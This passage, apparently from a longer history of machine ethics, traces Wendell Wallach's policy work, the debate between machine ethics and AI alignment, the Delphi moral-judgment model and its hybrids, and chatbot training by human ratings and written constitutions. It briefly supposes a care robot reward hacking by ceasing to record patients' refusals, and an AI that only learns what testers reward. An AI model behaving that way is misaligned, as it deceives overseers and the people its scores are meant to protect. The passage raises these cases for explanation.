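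Global Future Councils are invitation-only groups of experts. They offer ideas on global problems and the governance of new technology, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII faculty to join World Economic Forum's Global Futures Councils* (2018), but they can't make rules. The World Economic Forum interviewed Wallach as co-chair for its podcast *A glimpse into the future of technology, values and policy* about which values should drive innovation and how policy could protect them. These are questions for governments and companies, and a person could answer them without any view on how a machine should make moral decisions.

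Wallach later joined the Forum's AI Council. His membership is sometimes dated 2018 to 2020, but 2018 is probably too early, because the Forum announced the council at Davos in January 2019, according to Pandaily's *World Economic Forum Establishes "A.I. Council"* (2019). The council first met in San Francisco that May, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global AI council to address governance gaps*. The OECD profile, which dates from before April 2020, lists Wallach as a current member. The confusion may come from the Forum's older Global Future Council on AI and robotics, to which Rossi belonged.

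The AI Council was one of six that the Forum set up to advise policymakers on new technologies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee co-chaired it, and the six councils had more than 200 members in total. With so many senior people involved, any result would be hard to trace to Wallach. VentureBeat reported that the Forum's technology centre was working on guidelines for how governments should buy AI and was working with New Zealand on the role of regulators; neither project required a machine to reason about ethics.

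The World Economic Forum drew on the six councils for its paper *Global Technology Governance* (2019). The paper defined governance as using authority to guide the behaviour of "individuals and organizations", and raised the questions of who is responsible when a machine-learning system treats someone unfairly and where that person can complain. This is much closer to Johnson's view that people and machines form one system than to the three approaches.

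### The 2018 white paper

The Forum's work on values in technology might seem a likelier place to find Wallach's ideas. In *Values, Ethics and Innovation*, Philbeck, Davis and Engtoft Larsen (2018) rejected the common views that technologies are neutral tools and that their development is inevitable. They argued that technologies embody their makers' values, and identified ten points at which others could influence those values, from school curricula and investment to product design. Their main example was cars. Steam and electric vehicles were once serious alternatives to petrol, but investment and political choices favoured petrol until it became very hard to replace.

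The World Economic Forum published "Values, Ethics and Innovation" on 6 August 2018, when Wallach's term as co-chair was at or near its end. All three authors were on the Forum's staff. They didn't mention Wallach, his council or *Moral Machines*, and presented the paper as a continuation of a book Davis had written with the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab. By September the Forum had a council with the same name as the paper, but it is unclear whether this replaced Wallach's. He may have influenced the authors in conversation, but no sign of this appears in print.

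The similarities in wording are weak evidence. Philbeck and colleagues used the phrase "silo busting", which is also in the title of Wallach's slides, but it is common management jargon. They also wrote of working from the top down and from the bottom up, meaning through government regulation and public attitudes. Their "moral role of technologies" owes more to the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argued that technologies have moral significance because they shape how people live. By that standard the contraceptive pill has a moral role, which would make it something like Moor's ethical impact agent, a level well below what Wallach and Allen were trying to achieve in machines.

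In *Policymakers can ensure the 4IR is fairer than the last three* (2019), an article that cited the white paper, the World Economic Forum said there was plenty of debate about values, but that it was too early to tell whether this would lead to action.

### Machine ethics in Wallach's policy advice

Wallach's policy advice rarely concerned building moral machines. According to YaleNews, he made three proposals to reporters at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2016. He wanted 10% of funding for AI and robotics research to go to studying and adapting to their effects on society, a committee to coordinate oversight, and a presidential order declaring that lethal autonomous weapons violate international humanitarian law.

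He came closest to using the ideas of *Moral Machines* in testimony on such weapons at a UN meeting the same year. He argued that autonomy and learning can make a weapon more accurate at particular tasks but less predictable overall, and that the risk grows with the power of its munitions. He and Allen had used a similar point about unpredictability to argue that machines in open settings need some moral capacity of their own, but with weapons Wallach took it as a reason to leave the decision to people.

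## Where machine ethics meets AI alignment

The value alignment discussed at the workshops is part of AI alignment, a wider field of research on making AI systems behave as people intend and in keeping with human values. People often use "AI alignment" and "machine ethics" interchangeably. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, who had both published research in machine ethics, tried to distinguish the two in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a position paper they presented at a Norwegian AI symposium in June 2025.

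### Different aims, values and origins

In Vishwanath and Slavkovik's account, machine ethicists try to build ethical theories into AI, while alignment researchers develop techniques for making it do what people intend. When the care robot's patient refuses a dose of medicine, a machine ethicist would ask whether the robot should put the patient's privacy or safety first. An alignment researcher might worry that the robot will stop recording refusals because each one lowers its score. That would be *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

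Machine ethicists mostly get their values from moral philosophy, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism, while alignment researchers more often ask what people can agree on, and borrow from political philosophy and the social sciences. Vishwanath and Slavkovik called alignment's connection with ethics "rather weak". They cited a survey by Ji and colleagues that gave alignment four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Only ethicality overlaps with machine ethics, so a lot of alignment research is outside the subject of *Moral Machines*.

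Vishwanath and Slavkovik traced machine ethics to the Andersons and to Wallach and Allen, and alignment to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. The division is a little too neat, because Wiener's title began "Some Moral and Technical Consequences", so machine ethicists could also claim the article. But if alignment researchers got their central problem from Wiener, they didn't need Wallach to find it. By Wallach's account, few AI researchers had heard of his field even in 2015.

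Vishwanath and Slavkovik also described alignment researchers as pessimists about AI and machine ethicists as optimists. That description doesn't fit Wallach and Allen, who argued for moral machines largely on the grounds that ordinary ones might do harm.

### Virtue or agreed principles

Wallach challenged alignment most directly in a chapter with Shannon Vallor, the philosopher who took part in the workshops. Wallach and Vallor (2020) gave it the same main title as the book, *Moral Machines*, and the subtitle "From value alignment to embodied virtue". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

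1. Making computers sensitive to norms, laws and human values is now an engineering problem as well as a philosophical one.
2. Researchers who approach it as value alignment tend to use concepts that are easy to compute, such as utility functions, goals and preferences.
3. These concepts have no ethical significance of their own, so the approach may lose something by leaving out concepts that do.
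4. People can be assured that human-level or superintelligent AI is safe and beneficial only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character.
5. Virtue is therefore a better long-term goal for AI safety research than value alignment.

Training an AI to maximise a score makes it utilitarian only if the score measures well-being. Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggested that current AI is arguably utilitarian by design because it is trained this way, but the score can count anything, including chess wins.

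The claim that safety requires virtue is much harder to defend. A system can be safe without any ethical concepts in it, as an elevator is. Wallach and Vallor limited their claim to AI at or above human level, which would meet situations that nobody had foreseen. Vallor's seat-belt example from the workshops supports them, since no fixed rule settles the case. But the example shows only that such a system needs good judgment. It might not need a moral character if, for instance, it asked people whenever a case was unclear.

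Alignment researchers worry that a machine's ethics might drift, and that worry applies here too. A stable character might prevent drift, but someone would have to check that the machine had one. Good behavior in every test would not be enough to show this, because the machine may only have learned what testers reward.

Wallach's doubts about whether a computer could have all the capacities behind moral judgment make the argument bleaker. If virtue depends on those capacities and safety depends on virtue, nobody could be assured that human-level AI was safe. The phrase "something like virtue" allows for the possibility that a machine might have a working substitute. Machine ethicists have started to build small-scale substitutes. Vishwanath and Slavkovik cited two projects, one of them Vishwanath's own, that combined neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error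 from rewards) to make "virtuous agents", but they said these had been tried only on toy problems.

Wallach also did not think that philosophers had a finished theory of virtue ready for engineers. Introducing Vallor on a podcast in January 2022, he said they had both expressed concern that ethical philosophy was inadequate for the problems AI raises (Carnegie Council, 2022).

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, writing in the same year as Wallach and Vallor, saw the task differently. In a passage that Vishwanath and Slavkovik quote, he argued that because people reasonably disagree about values, the task is to "find a way of selecting appropriate principles" that they can all live with, rather than to identify the correct moral theory and put it into machines. He considered three ways to do this. One is to look for principles that people with different beliefs already share, as many do with human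 rights. Another is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people choose principles without knowing their own wealth, sex or social position. The third is a democratic process.

Wallach and Vallor asked what kind of system could be trusted, while Gabriel asked who gets to decide what it should do. Gabriel's question is harder to avoid, because whoever builds a virtuous machine still has to choose the virtues, and people disagree about those too. An honest friend and a tactful one would give different answers to the same question. Agreeing on principles still leaves disagreement about how to apply them. People can accept "respect autonomy" and disagree about whether the law should require seat belts.

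### Delphi and the case for hybrids

Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgments, is the clearest case of AI researchers taking up the three-way scheme. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (named after Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, not Colin Allen) put a first version online in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the journal paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025.

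The team started with an 11-billion-parameter language model that had already been given extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations, assembled from four existing datasets. Most of the judges were educated, white online workers in the United States. Given a short description of an action, Delphi classes it as good, neutral or bad and adds a phrase such as "it's rude". It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

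On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time. With no examples in the prompt, older GPT models scored between 60.2% (GPT-3) and 79.5% (GPT-4). GPT-3 reached 82.8% when the researchers included some examples, so the real gap was smaller than in their headline comparison. Delphi also had an advantage because the test examples came from the same collection as its training data. All of these figures measure agreement with the judges, who may be wrong.

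Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 statements. It rejected about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth and class, its worst result. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the answers Delphi had learned apparently described how the world treats people. Delphi also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it offensive.

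Allen, who had already written a critique with the philosopher Brett Karlan, had criticised the first version of Delphi in a Carnegie Council podcast with Wallach, released on 9 May 2022. Wallach wrongly said in his introduction that OpenAI had built Delphi. Allen said that a single word could mislead the system. It condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, but accepted genocide if it saved a certain number of people. Allen also got it to judge that putting such a system on the internet was unacceptable.

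His deeper complaint was that the team had rejected top-down methods and gone straight to bottom-up ones. By his account in the Carnegie Council transcript, they "completely failed to consider" a hybrid, although he had been recommending one since 2000. Wallach also said he had asked some of the field's better-known researchers, and the team had consulted none of them.

Wallach and Allen overstated how unusual Delphi was. Wallach said nobody before Delphi had seriously tried to build a machine that could make moral judgments, but a 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues described 48 ethical machines. Delphi was new in that anyone could ask it about almost anything.

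By 2025 the Delphi team's position was close to Allen's. Jiang and colleagues still defended starting from the bottom up. They argued that machines apply abstract rules badly when the rules conflict, as when telling the truth would hurt someone's feelings, and that learning from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values. But they now said that machine morality also needs top-down constraints, to reduce the biases a system picks up from its data. They cited *Moral Machines* both as a source on the top-down approach and in support of combining it with the bottom-up one.

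The citation is evidence that Jiang and colleagues used Wallach and Allen's work, but it was not their main source. They took their framework from Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in people's judgments about cases, and later added that ethics must "work from both ends". They could have reached a hybrid from Rawls alone. Allen's criticism may have pushed them towards it, but journalists had also reported on Delphi's failings in 2021, and the philosopher Regina Rini co-wrote the 2025 paper.

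### Delphi's two hybrids

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of adding top-down guidance. For *Delphi+*, they picked 78,131 questions that people had typed into the public demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Paid workers corrected Delphi's answers, and the team retrained the model with the results. In the human-rights test, the share of rejected statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. This is a weak hybrid, because the researchers chose the topics but crowdworkers still supplied the answers, without any stated principle.

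*Delphi-Hybrid* is closer to what Wallach and Allen meant. It uses ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".

1. The program rephrases the situation and splits it into parts. "Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" contains "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi judges the whole, the rephrasings and the parts. It classes "achieve a greater good" as positive and "mass genocide" as negative.
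3. Separate rules based on Gert's principles produce their own judgments.
4. The program marks each pair of judgments that contradict each other, discards some to reduce the conflict, and takes a majority vote among the rest. In this example the result is negative.

The program uses points to decide which judgments to discard. Keeping one of Delphi's judgments of the whole situation or of a rephrasing earns 3 points. Keeping a rule's judgment earns 1 point, as does resolving a contradiction by dropping at least one of the conflicting judgments. Suppose one rule's judgment contradicts two of Delphi's 3-point judgments. Keeping all three earns 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points. Dropping the rule's judgment earns 3 + 3 for Delphi's judgments and 2 for the resolved contradictions, a total of 8, so the program drops the rule's judgment.

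A principle in this system is therefore one of several considerations and can be outweighed. The LIDA model had the same weakness, since a strong enough proposal could outlast a sound objection. The system's benefit is that people can see and correct the judgments that led to its answer. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged questions that had been difficult for Delphi and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. The experiment shows that a hybrid can reduce the kind of mistake Allen described, but the improvement is small.

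Vishwanath and Slavkovik quoted a criticism by Lamberti and colleagues that the Delphi team relied on Rawls but left out what he meant by justice, a "significant missed opportunity".

Allen had moved on to a different question by 2022. He and Karlan were working on "machine wisdom", by which they meant understanding the limits of one's own knowledge, and they looked for it in the people who plan, design, program, sell and use a system. In the Carnegie Council podcast, Allen asked why airline pilots must train for failures in a simulator when buyers of self-driving cars don't have to. This brings him close to Deborah Johnson's position.

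### Human ratings and written principles

Most people who now ask a machine for moral advice ask a general chatbot, and developers shape its answers mainly in two ways. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices. The prediction commonly uses the formula from the kidney-exchange study, with e^*r* in place of the patient's score *p*. If two answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first about 73% of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

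Vishwanath and Slavkovik presented this as a way to collect the overlapping consensus that Gabriel had in mind, but it seems closer to a majority vote. If 70 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 30 find it offensive, the blunt answer gets the higher score even though the 30 have not agreed to it.

The other way is to train the chatbot on written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution of more than 20,000 words that sets out the values and character of its Claude models (Rozenshtein, 2026, *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*). According to a summary of a podcast by Lawfare, a law and national security outlet, Anthropic uses the document in both the supervised learning stage of training, in which a model imitates example answers, and the reinforcement learning stage.

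The three labels fit these methods only loosely. Training on ratings is mostly bottom-up, although a company can steer it through its instructions to raters. Training on a constitution is a hybrid, because it starts from stated principles, like a top-down approach, but the model learns to act on them from examples and scores rather than executing them as instructions. A developer that uses both methods also has a hybrid, so the label does little to distinguish one chatbot from another. These systems also lack a central part of Allen's proposal, in which the machine itself could revise its principles after reflecting on what happened, whereas Anthropic's staff revise Claude's principles.

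Researchers who use the labels in this area still credit the people who introduced them. Vishwanath and Slavkovik attributed them to the 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, while Jiang and colleagues cited the book. Vishwanath and Slavkovik also took functional morality from the book, and said that self-driving cars already have it because they can assess dangers and plan routes. That is generous, since a car can avoid a pedestrian without registering anything moral about the situation. Vishwanath and Slavkovik used the labels only to describe machine ethics, and discussed alignment in terms of reward hacking, human feedback and social choice. Allen still applies the scheme to newer systems, and Ford's video interview *Colin Allen* (2025) has a chapter on how the top-down and bottom-up approaches compare as AI becomes more capable.

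Current alignment work matches Wallach's ideas more closely on virtue. The Lawfare summary describes Claude's constitution as grounded in virtue ethics and practical judgment instead of rigid rules, much as Wallach and Vallor had recommended. But Anthropic could have drawn this approach from many sources. In an account of its work on the "moral formation" of AI, Anthropic said it sought feedback on the constitution from people in different fields and traditions, and later held talks with religious, philosophical and cultural communities that have long thought about virtue. Allen said in the 2022 podcast that the idea of learning to be ethical from other people's examples goes back to the ancient Greeks.
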